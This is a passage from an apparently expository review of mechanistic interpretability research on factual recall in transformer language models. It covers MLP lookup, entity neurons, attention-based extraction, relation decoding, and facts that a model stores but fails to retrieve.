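The excess is 0 for a neuron that only adds its evidence for the two names, and 1 for an ideal AND gate. In neurons that feed directly into the attention head that reads the sport, the activation function typically produced only about 23% of the excess. The rest was already present in the neuron's input, so most of the combining of the names happened in earlier layers.

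Their second idea was that early MLPs convert each name into an almost unique code, as a hash function does in computing, and later MLPs look up the sport for that code. Such a step would be useful because of a limitation of sums. For any linear function f of the summed names,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If f gives the first two high scores for basketball, it must also give a high score to at least one of the other two. A code that isn't a simple sum avoids this.

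The strict form of this idea also failed. If it were right, information about the sport would be absent from the coding layers and then appear suddenly, but classifiers trained on each layer improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones from the start, which would not happen if the early layers computed a general-purpose code. Still, the MLPs broke up much of the additive structure, so some version of coding and lookup may be part of the mechanism.

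The search did find one neuron with an understandable role, in layer 5. It responds more to baseball players than to others, and disabling it makes the model worse at predicting baseball. But on other text it also responds to apparently unrelated words, such as "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links".

After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues essentially gave up on a complete explanation. They suspect there may be little left to find, because memorised facts follow no common rule and training need not arrange the weights in a way people can understand. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a larger version of the embedding table, with entries for whole names instead of single tokens. It's also possible that they had too little data to identify the mechanism, since they studied 1,500 facts in five layers with about 10,000 neurons each.

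### Neurons that stand for one entity

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) later found a simpler arrangement in another model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they looked for neurons that respond to one person or place regardless of what the prompt asks. They called these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. For each of 200 popular entities, they ranked every MLP neuron by how strongly and consistently it responded to prompts about that entity.

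In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. To test whether these neurons affect recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by a negative number. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. However, reversing a neuron is a harsher intervention than switching it off, and may actively push the state away from Obama.

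Yona and colleagues then tried to recover facts without the name. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they set the state at "X" to an average over many entities and activated the Obama neuron there. They ran this test on 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. The right answer was among the model's top five words in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron or none. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than a fixed strength would.

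The same neuron usually responds to misspellings of a subject's name, and in the cases tested it also responded to acronyms and to the name in other languages. It therefore seems to register who the subject is rather than how the name is written. In terms of triggers and carriers, the neuron is more like an identifier for the subject than a store of facts about it. Activating it leads to many different facts, and the question determines which one the model recalls.

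This need not contradict the results for Michael Jordan, because one neuron in layer 2 could identify a person while different neurons in later layers supply the individual facts. But Yona and colleagues found weaker effects in the other six models they tested, and they studied only popular entities, so obscure subjects may not have a dedicated neuron.

### How many layers a fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied whole layers instead of neurons, asking which layers must process the subject before the model can answer correctly. They judged success by the model's actual answer, so their results don't depend on projecting intermediate states onto the vocabulary.

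The experiments used LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts whose single-token answer the model predicts correctly. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

Their first operation, lock, finds the point where the subject needs no more processing. They copy the subject's state after a given layer into all the layers above it, so those layers can't develop it further, and run the rest of the model as usual. The answer has become available at the earliest layer where they can lock the subject and the model still answers "German".

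On average this was layer 4.61 in LLaMA and layer 7.97 in Qwen, though some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers. These points are surprisingly early, given that the attributes rate in GPT-2 XL keeps rising almost to the last layer. The models are different, but a likely explanation is that much of the later enrichment adds attributes the prompt doesn't need.

"Available" has a limited meaning here, because every later layer can still process the end of the prompt after the subject's state is locked. The locked state might contain "German", or only enough about Angela Merkel for later layers to look up her language. In most of these prompts, the relation also comes before the subject, so the subject's state can already draw on the words "mother tongue". Hochman and colleagues compared the two word orders and found no strong general trend, but they had few prompts that begin with the subject.

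The second operation, isolate, tests whether all the layers up to that point are necessary:

1. The first layer on a chosen path receives the clean embeddings of "Angela Merkel".
2. Each later layer on the path receives the output of the previous layer on the path.
3. The layers in between receive states from a run with another subject, such as "Bill Gates", whose answer would be "English".

If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers to process Angela Merkel. To find a path, Hochman and colleagues start at the embeddings and jump as far up as they can without changing the answer, then repeat from there. In their example, jumping to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German", and the next jump can go to layer 8. They call the result a minimal path because every layer on it is necessary, though other paths may be shorter.

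| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer available, mean layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean path length, counting the embeddings | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean final layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Most facts need several layers, which is evidence against the idea that a single layer retrieves them. The evidence for skipping layers is weaker in LLaMA than the paper's title suggests. Two thirds of LLaMA's paths use every layer up to the end, and its average path skips only 0.7 layers, compared with 2.0 in Qwen.

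The final state on a path is necessary but often not enough. Replacing it and everything above it with Bill Gates's states eliminated the right answer in more than 99% of cases. But when Hochman and colleagues kept only this state and replaced all the earlier ones, LLaMA answered correctly in just 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44%. Later tokens apparently read from the subject at several stages, so the state at the end of enrichment doesn't always contain everything the model uses.

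To find alternative paths, they let the search continue beyond the layer at which the answer normally becomes available. In about four fifths of cases, this produced a different path, usually longer and much deeper. In about a third of cases, they could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They suggest this helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts far from the sites that causal tracing had identified. An edit may work by changing a necessary step, even if the fact isn't stored there.

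These experiments show that deeper layers can process a subject well enough for the model to answer, but not that they normally do so. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses the alternative paths in an ordinary run or whether they are just remnants of training. The depth of these paths depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of an earlier state instead of Bill Gates's states, the alternative paths ended about three to four layers later, while the original paths barely changed. The search tries only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so there may be more redundancy than it found.

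### A product of prompt and weights

Suppose the state at "Needle" clearly encodes "Seattle" by layer 20. In the example of the clerk and the table, this is like the clerk finding the Space Needle's row and copying "Seattle" onto a slip of paper. The slip contains the full 2 bits of information about the city, as much as the landmark and the table together. But the clerk would have written "Rome" if someone had picked the Colosseum, or if the table had paired the Space Needle with Rome, so we can't tell from the slip whether the landmark or the table supplied the link.

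Finding the answer in an enriched state also doesn't show whether the subject tokens or the weights carried the fact. The athlete study is more informative because it controlled what else could enter the state while the sport became readable.

Each neuron in an MLP adds its column of W_out to the output, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on both the prompt and W_in. If an experimenter changed W_in so that "Space Needle" activated the neurons that normally respond to "Colosseum", the model could answer "Rome" even if W_out stayed the same. The link between a subject and its attributes depends on which columns of W_out the subject's name activates, and therefore on both matrices.

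The enriched state is not a carrier, because overwriting it can change the answer only for that run. An edit might make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Seattle" once, but the next time someone asks about the Space Needle, the model computes a new state from the same parameters.

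## How attention brings the answer to the last token

The enriched state is at "Needle", but the model makes its prediction at "downtown", and only attention can move information between the two. According to the fourth premise, the model has already retrieved "Seattle" from its weights before this step, and attention only moves it to the end of the prompt. But attention heads have their own weights, which could supply part of the answer.

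### Blocking the path

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find the layers where the necessary information moves between tokens. To stop "downtown" from attending to "Needle" at a given layer, they set the attention weight between the two tokens to zero in every head of that layer. Causal tracing is instead used to find the states that hold the information.

They blocked attention in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, moving this window through the model. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, so a probability of 50% would drop to 20%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the reduction was largest at earlier layers. The subject's information moved at the same layers whether the subject came before or after the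 relation. So "downtown" has usually taken in the relation by the time it takes in information from "Needle".

Some of the 60% drop comes from blocking attention to the first token of the prompt, which is often part of the subject. In these models, blocking the first token does substantial damage whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left it open, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40%. The effect of blocking the other tokens shrank proportionally more in some layers, falling from about 20% to less than 5% in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J. Both peaks were still clear, but 40% is probably the better estimate for the subject.

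The last token of the name matters most. When the last position could attend to that token but to no other part of the name, the model usually still made the same prediction. When it could not attend to that token, the probability of the prediction typically fell by 50% to 100%.

Knockout has a weakness that Geva and colleagues call leakage. If "is" attends to "Needle" at layer 10, then "downtown" can pick up information about the building from "is", even if the experimenter blocks "downtown" from attending to "Needle" at layers 26 to 34. Blocking several layers at once reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A large drop is therefore good evidence that the direct path matters at those layers, but a small drop does not show that the information is unnecessary.

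### When attention names the answer

The information that moves from "Needle" to "downtown" might be the city or only the identity of the building. To find out, Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention layer at the last position onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event if the top-ranked word matched the model's final prediction. They did the same for the MLP layers, then repeated the attention test with some tokens blocked.

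| Output tested, and what the last position could attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all tokens | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, subject tokens only | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, last subject token and last position only | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLPs, all tokens | 31.3% | 41.0% |

The figures are the share of queries with an extraction event in at least one layer. Attention produces such an event in about twice as many queries as the MLPs do, and it does so in the layers where blocking attention to the subject harms the prediction most. But an output counts only if it ranks the answer first, so the measure would miss several MLPs that each raised the score of "Seattle" moderately, even if the prediction depended on their sum.

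The answer usually isn't the top word in the subject's own state, so attention can't simply copy the top word from there. In GPT-2 XL, the answer's average rank in that state is 999.5, and the attention output moves it to first place. A rank of 1,000 out of 50,257 is still within the top 2% of the vocabulary, as expected of a state that encodes hundreds of attributes. A few very poor ranks can greatly increase an average, so the typical rank may be better.

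The jump in rank from 999.5 to first does not prove that attention supplied the answer either. The projection applies the unembedding matrix to the state, while a head applies its own matrix, so a head could extract "Seattle" from directions that the projection gives little weight. Nanda and colleagues built an athlete classifier from a head's weights, which suggests that heads do read states this way.

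Geva and colleagues also tested how much attention relies on the earlier enrichment of the subject's state. When they replaced the enriched state with an earlier version, in some runs just the embeddings, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Using early versions of the relation tokens reduced it less, and most of these tokens' usefulness was already present after the first layer. So enrichment contributes a lot to extraction, but attention can sometimes extract the answer without it.

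### Associations in the heads' own weights

A head multiplies the state it reads by a matrix, and a matrix can store pairs of keys and values, as W_out does in ROME's account of the MLP. To see which pairs a head stores, Geva and colleagues compared its matrix W with the embedding table E. With one row of E per token, they computed

G = E W Eᵀ

which has an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The entry for "iPod" and "Apple" shows how strongly the head would raise "Apple" if it read the bare embedding of "iPod". In one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, "Apple" is among the top entries for "iPod", along with "Macintosh" and "Mac".

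In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its ten highest entries for at least one token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, these token-answer pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the queries, and each of them encoded hundreds of such pairs.

If an attention head links "iPod" to "Apple", its weights may be a second carrier of that fact. An experimenter could in principle change the link to "Sony" and get a new answer about the iPod Classic without editing an MLP. Geva and colleagues read the weights but did not edit them. Meng and colleagues did edit late attention, and their edits generalised poorly. This is some evidence against a second carrier, though a failed edit may be as poor a guide to where a fact is stored as a successful one.

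The measure is also approximate because, in a real run, the head reads the enriched state at the last subject token, which may have little in common with the embedding of "iPod". Chance matches are a smaller concern. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so for a name of three tokens, a search through one layer covers at most 25 × 3 × 10 = 750 entries, or about 1.5% of the vocabulary. Common words would appear more often than that, but are very unlikely to appear 30% of the time.

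A more serious problem is that many of the pairs are not facts about a particular subject. The heads that most often perform extraction link "Finnish" with "Finland", "Chicago" with "Illinois", "stadt" with "Germany" and "Sven" with "Swedish". For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, a head in layer 44 links the token "van" to "Amsterdam". Changing that link would affect every Dutch name containing "van", so the head encodes a rule about names rather than a fact about van Limborch.

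A head that turns an internal code for Seattle into the word "Seattle" fails the test of leaving other answers alone, as the rows of the unembedding matrix do. It translates an answer that something earlier must have supplied. A head carries the fact only if its weights link something specific to the Space Needle with the city. This seems plausible for "iPod" and "Apple", because the token "iPod" nearly identifies the subject. The evidence is much weaker for most names that span several tokens.

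Theory leaves both possibilities open. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer model with no MLPs that recalls facts correctly, using one head for the subject and another for the relation. Such a model can store facts only in its embeddings or attention matrices. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that attention can also replace the MLP in their geometric model, with one head per relation. Each head copies one block of the subject's embedding, so the embeddings still hold the facts.

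*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds the opposite division of labour in models that memorise whole sequences. Attention heads learn to represent which sequence the model is processing, and the MLPs use this to predict the next token. Memorising a sequence is a different task from answering a question about a subject, but in these models attention seems to do little more than pass the sequence's identity to the MLP weights that store its content.

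### Heads that read the subject, the relation or both

Geva and colleagues describe the state at the last position as a query that holds the relation, which attention uses to pick the matching attribute from the subject. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found a less orderly process. It studied Pythia 2.8B with 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten words.

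Because a hidden state is a running total, applying the unembedding matrix to one component's output gives the amount that this component adds to the score of each word, a technique called direct logit attribution. A head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could divide it further. Leaving out normalisation,

contribution to "Italy" = sum over j of weight(j) · x(j) W · u

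where x(j) is the state at token j, W is the head's matrix and u is the unembedding vector for "Italy". Adding up the terms for "The Colosseum" gives the subject's share, and adding up those for "is in the country of" gives the relation's share.

They averaged both shares over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject tokens contributed more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation tokens did, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that the boundary of the mixed class is fuzzy.

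Subject heads extract attributes of the subject even when the prompt is about something else. For example, one promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", which Chughtai and colleagues describe as misfiring. The heads specialise in different kinds of attribute. One in layer 17 yields "USA" for Jordan, "Italy" for the Colosseum and "England" for Stephen Hawking. Another, which normally extracts an athlete's sport, yields "fight" for the Colosseum.

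Relation heads attend to the relation tokens and raise the scores of many possible answers at once. For the Colosseum prompt, they raise countries in general, without favouring Italy. To test whether these heads' outputs depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues inserted the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another. This did not reduce average performance on sports prompts, but it slightly weakened the preference for the right answer on country prompts. The MLPs at the last position also raise a whole category of answers, by amounts that hardly depend on the subject.

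Mixed heads read both the relation tokens and the subject tokens. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one head in layer 22 raises "games" by 1.08 and "basketball" by 1.03 when it reads the relation tokens. Reading the subject tokens adds 0.27 to "games" and 0.40 to "basketball", which brings the totals to 1.35 and 1.43 and puts "basketball" ahead.

### How the contributions add up

A simplified case shows why adding such crude contributions works. Suppose the subject heads raise the scores of "Italy", "Rome" and "ruins" by 5 each, the relation heads raise "Italy", "Spain" and "Peru" by 5 each, and no other words matter. With the subject heads alone, three words tie for first place and "Italy" has a probability of about 33%. The relation heads alone produce another three-way tie. Together they give "Italy" a score of 10 and the other four words a score of 5:

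P(Italy) = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 4e⁵) ≈ 97%

Italy gets the highest score because it is the only word that both groups of heads promote. Neither group alone combines the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy with the fact that the prompt asks for a country. Softmax then turns Italy's 5-point lead into a probability close to 1.

The model's final rankings look like the result of such a sum. Its top three answers are "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome" for the Colosseum prompt, and "France", "Belgium" and "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower. In both cases, the second answer is a country with no connection to the building, and the third is an attribute of the building that isn't a country.

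Chughtai and colleagues found that, across the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures exclude several components that lower that score. The results differed widely between relations. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised the model's loss by 710% on prompts about the country a landmark is in, but by only 11% on prompts about the main nutrient in a food.

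The 24% also depends on the measure used. A head that raises the scores of all countries equally adds a lot to the score of "Italy" but nothing to its lead over "Spain". Relation heads would therefore account for almost none of the lead over "Spain" but a great deal of the lead over "Rome". This explains why studies that compare two answers of the same kind, as many patching experiments do, tend to miss these heads.

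In the additive account, relation tokens act as triggers in their own right. The word "country" doesn't contain "Italy", but it leads the model to retrieve a list of countries from its weights, including Italy. The list would be the same if the prompt were about the Taj Mahal. A model could sometimes guess the right answer from this list alone, but the link between the Colosseum and Italy has to come through the subject.

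It is less clear whether the relation also affects what attention takes from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads where it does, all related to countries. For example, the head in layer 17 that outputs countries attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell which of five relations a text expressed, using what each attention head adds at the position just before the answer. Across three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, the classifiers were right 90% to 91% of the time. With only the part that each head takes from the last subject token, accuracy was about 65%, well above the 20% expected from guessing.

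This could mean that the heads take different information from the subject depending on the relation. But the prompts contained the full text, with blanks for the names, before the model had to fill it in, so the subject's state could already reflect the relation. Some relations also suit only certain kinds of subject, so identifying a subject as a film or a river would narrow down the possible relations. Most information about the relation comes from tokens other than the subject, which fits the additive account well enough.

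Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but a larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, has a head that attends only to the relation tokens and still favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers prevented the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head favoured the same sports for every athlete. Without this intervention, facts about the athlete had evidently moved to the word "sport" before the head used them.

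This is an actual case of the leakage that Geva and colleagues warned about. It is also a problem for attribution, because the method credits "sport" with a contribution that came from the athlete's name. In a long prompt, where information can pass through many tokens, the division into subject and relation heads may become misleading. The dataset is also small and consists mostly of common categories such as sports and countries.

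### Reading a relation with one linear map

If a single head extracts the answer, the step from the subject's state to the answer should be close to linear, because a head with fixed attention weights only multiplies by a matrix. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tests this by approximating everything the model does after the subject's state s, for one relation, with

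W s + b

where W and b are the same for every subject. The approximation is faithful if it predicts the same answer as the full model. In GPT-J, it beat random guessing consistently and reproduced the model's behaviour for most relations. Simpler versions that left out W did much worse.

The result suggests that, for these relations, the subject's state already contains the answer and the later layers apply one general operation to extract it. But a matrix can also memorise arbitrary pairs, so this inference is safe only if the map works for subjects not used to fit it. Ravfogel and colleagues tested their linear maps on new subjects, with moderate success.

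The method fails for some relations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear approximation was faithful more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. The model must do something non-linear with these subjects after the point where the linear map is applied. The company's state may only identify the company, with later MLPs looking up the executive. Attention would then not be moving the answer for such facts, because the model would not have retrieved it yet.

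### Extraction in other languages

Attention's dominance in extraction may partly reflect the choice of English models. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* repeats the knockout and extraction tests on the left-to-right models XGLM and EuroLLM and the encoder-decoder model mT5. The subject's information again reaches the last position late. But the other tokens matter at nearly all layers, and in EuroLLM and mT5 their influence peaks both early and late, so the relation doesn't always arrive before the subject.

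In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs play a large part in producing the answer. To check whether they were only repeating what an earlier attention layer had extracted, the researchers counted the cases in which an MLP produced the answer first. There were many such cases for most languages, but in English attention still dominated, as in GPT-2 XL. In mT5, the layers that attend from the decoder to the encoder did most of the extraction.

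The study also tests directly whether the last position holds a query. The researchers took the state at the end of "The capital of France is" and inserted it, at the same layer, at the end of "The language spoken in Germany is". With states from the middle layers, the model often answered "Berlin". The inserted state evidently encoded that the question was about a capital, but not which country's, so the model took the country from the second prompt. With states from later layers, the model answered "Paris", because it had already extracted the answer.

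This is clear causal evidence that the relation and the answer reach the last position at different times. It doesn't show whether the model selects the right attribute or adds together the scores from two lists of candidates. If the inserted state had already raised the scores of many capitals, and later heads then raised the scores of everything associated with Germany, "Berlin" would also score highest.

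In XGLM and EuroLLM, inserting a state from a middle layer of an English prompt into a prompt in another language passes on the relation but not the language. When the researchers inserted the state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish question about France's official language, the models often gave the capital with its Spanish spelling, "París". States from slightly later layers also pass on English, so a Spanish question about the capital of England would get the answer "London" instead of "Londres". The subject's state works with both kinds of inserted state, so the link between England and its capital seems to be shared between languages, while the final extraction depends on the language of the prompt. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same time, and the experiment could not separate them.

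### Questions with several answers

When a model lists three French cities, each city it has already named is a correct answer that it must not repeat. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied such lists in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked for cities in a country, songs by an artist and films with an actor, and analysed only lists with three correct entries. The models produced three correct entries for about 70% of the countries, but for fewer than 15% of the artists and actors.

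At the last position, attention in the middle layers mainly raises the score of the subject itself, for example "France". The MLPs then raise the scores of all the answers, including those already listed, by much more than attention does. From around layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowers their scores, and the MLPs strengthen this effect. After "Paris", the model therefore raises the scores of both Paris and Lyon, then lowers the score of Paris.

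To check that the MLPs depend on the subject, Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to the subject in all layers and compared the MLP outputs with and without the block. The MLPs raised the answers less when the subject was blocked. Blocking attention to an earlier answer also weakened the new answers, though to a smaller degree, so an earlier answer such as "Paris" helps the model recall "Lyon" as well as keeping it from repeating "Paris".

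Here, attention seems to move the subject to the end of the prompt first, and MLPs at the last position then supply the answers. This is nearly the reverse of the order in the fourth premise. Both steps still depend on the weights, and the prompt still doesn't contain the new answer. But an edit that targeted only the subject's tokens in early layers might miss the weights that matter for such a question.

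The two orders are hard to tell apart with the methods available. Attention also raised the answers for cities noticeably at around layer 25, and it might bring other answers in a form that projection onto the vocabulary cannot reveal. In that case, the MLPs would only amplify what the model had already recalled at the subject. Yan and Jia acknowledge that they cannot separate recall from amplification, and note that a model could store the same fact in several places and do both in alternating layers.

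## Facts that are stored but not retrieved

If the weights carry facts and the prompt only selects them, a model should sometimes fail to recall a fact that its weights contain. Suppose someone asks the clerk about "the Needle", and no row in the table has that label. The clerk can't answer, even though the table contains "Seattle". Asking with the right label would retrieve it, which would be impossible if the row were blank.

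To show that a fact is stored, an experimenter has to keep the weights fixed and find another input that produces the answer. The new input must not contain the answer or give it away, and the model must do better than guessing without working the answer out from other facts. Showing that a model never learned a fact is harder, because there is always another prompt to try. Failure on many different prompts, including ones that closely resemble the training text, is good evidence but not proof.

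### The same weights, two prompts

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, ran this test on two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, using made-up countries and capitals. They fine-tuned one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the other on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The table shows how often each copy gave the right capital for 300 of the new facts.

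| Prompt | Statements only | Five forms first |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The scores in the "statements only" column all come from a single set of weights, which produces nearly every capital after one prompt and none after another. The score for the list entry ("- Capital of X:") stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the new statements, so weak learning alone does not explain the failure.

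The difference between the two copies' weights arose before either copy had seen the new facts, so it must concern how to retrieve capitals rather than which capital belongs to which country. The earlier training helped even when it used the wrong capitals for other countries, raising average accuracy on the two colon prompts that begin with "The capital of" and "- Capital of" from 1.2% to 68.1%.

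To find out what blocked retrieval, Jang and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of "The capital of X is" and inserted it at the end of the list entry. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did one from a question about a currency (94.6%). Those states can't contain the capital of X, so the model must have retrieved it from its weights.

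Much of the effect of these early-layer swaps came from replacing the colon with "is". Every prompt contained the subject's name, and the model still failed, so the trigger for these facts must include the words just before the answer.

Training on a single sentence pattern is unusual, and pretraining text states most facts in more than one way. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on the list entry without any intervention. The experiment shows that a model can store a fact and completely fail to retrieve it, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary models.

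Longer training texts produce a milder version of the same failure. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, a conference paper without peer review, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on biographies of 10,000 invented people, then on questions about half of them. The model still reproduced the biographies with at least 97.2% accuracy, but correctly answered only 35.9% of questions about the other half. Mixing biographies and questions from the start raised this to 74.7%. Without mixing, the model did best on the birth date (78.9%), which came first in each biography, and much worse on the employer (16.4%), which came fifth. This is probably because the model had learned to produce the employer after four other facts about the person, which the question left out.

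### Empty shelves and lost keys

Outside researchers cannot run such experiments on the largest commercial models because the weights and training data are secret. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore define storage by a model's behaviour in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions about each.

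Two of the ten tasks test whether the model has encoded the fact, which is the paper's term for storing it. The model receives the original Wikipedia text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and must either continue it or answer a question placed at the end. Four tasks ask about the fact without this context. Two of these are direct questions, whose answer comes later in the source text (where did Oasis first play?), and two are reversed (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). The remaining four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

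The model answers each question eight times. Its grade is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and it passes if g is above 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two context tasks, and as known if it passes all four questions. An encoded fact that the model does not know is a recall failure. Calderon and colleagues always measure encoding without letting the model reason first, because reasoning might produce an answer that was never stored.

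They tested 13 models, including versions of Google's Gemini and Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The strongest had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, yet without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Recall failures made up more than 70% of all failures in GPT-5.2 and an even larger share in stronger models. Increasing model size mainly improved storage. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion), while recall failures became a growing share of the errors.

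Rare facts are also often stored but not recalled. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

The definitions exaggerate these gaps, however, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A model that passed each task with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, would pass at least one of the two context tasks for 99.4% of facts, but all four questions for only 0.92⁴, or about 72%. It would appear to have a serious recall problem even though every task was equally hard.

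Calderon and colleagues chose the asymmetry deliberately, because they reason that reproducing a fact once shows it is stored, whereas knowledge should survive rewording. Results for the same fact are also surely correlated, which makes the distortion smaller than in this example. But the headline figures of 95% and about 70% are still not measurements of the same kind. The context might also narrow down the answer, although the team selected facts it judged hard to guess.

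### What reasoning recovers

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for the final answer, but the model generates it from the same weights, so it adds no outside information. If the reasoning makes the model answer correctly, the weights must have held either the fact itself or enough to infer or guess it.

With reasoning, the share of facts that the strongest models failed to recall dropped to 11% or 12%. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5% to 20% of those not encoded. This difference is what one would expect if reasoning mostly helps models find stored facts. But it could also arise if reasoning helps them infer facts, because a model that has not encoded a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it,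 as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. They favour the retrieval explanation because each of their questions needs only one fact.

It's not obvious why reasoning should help with a question like where Oasis first played. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Thinking to Recall*. One is that extra tokens give the model more computation, regardless of their content. They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On the first set, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

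Filler never matched real reasoning, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, as measured by whether at least one of several sampled answers was right. Recalling related facts evidently gives the model a better trigger for the one it needs.

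The method is also risky because the model may invent some of these facts. Reasoning chains with false intermediate statements were substantially more likely to end in a false answer.

### Reaching the subject through a situation

People often need a fact without asking for it outright. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) compares direct questions about a country's capital with a short story. In the story, someone arrives in a named country and heads to "the country's political capital", and the model has to say which city they go to. The question itself does not name the country. The study covered nine models of up to 12 billion parameters and 1,742 facts in five languages. The travellers had made-up names that did not appear in several large text collections.

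Liu and colleagues report that the stories generally reduced accuracy, but the overall loss in English was small, from about 81.8% to 80.4% when averaged equally over their nine models and nine relations. Some individual losses were much larger. On questions about people's native languages, LLaMA-1B's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 79.2% in English and from 60.0% to 35.4% in Arabic. Accuracy rose slightly on English questions about continents and manufacturers.

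Capitals had the largest average loss in English, about five points. In the stories, Gemma-3-12B failed on 43 capitals that it had named correctly when asked directly. Some of these may not be recall failures. The dataset has 336 capitals, far more than there are countries, so some are probably capitals of regions or former states. If a story's traveller arrives in Bavaria and heads to the country's political capital, the correct destination is Berlin, even if the expected answer is Munich.

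### Choosing the wrong fact

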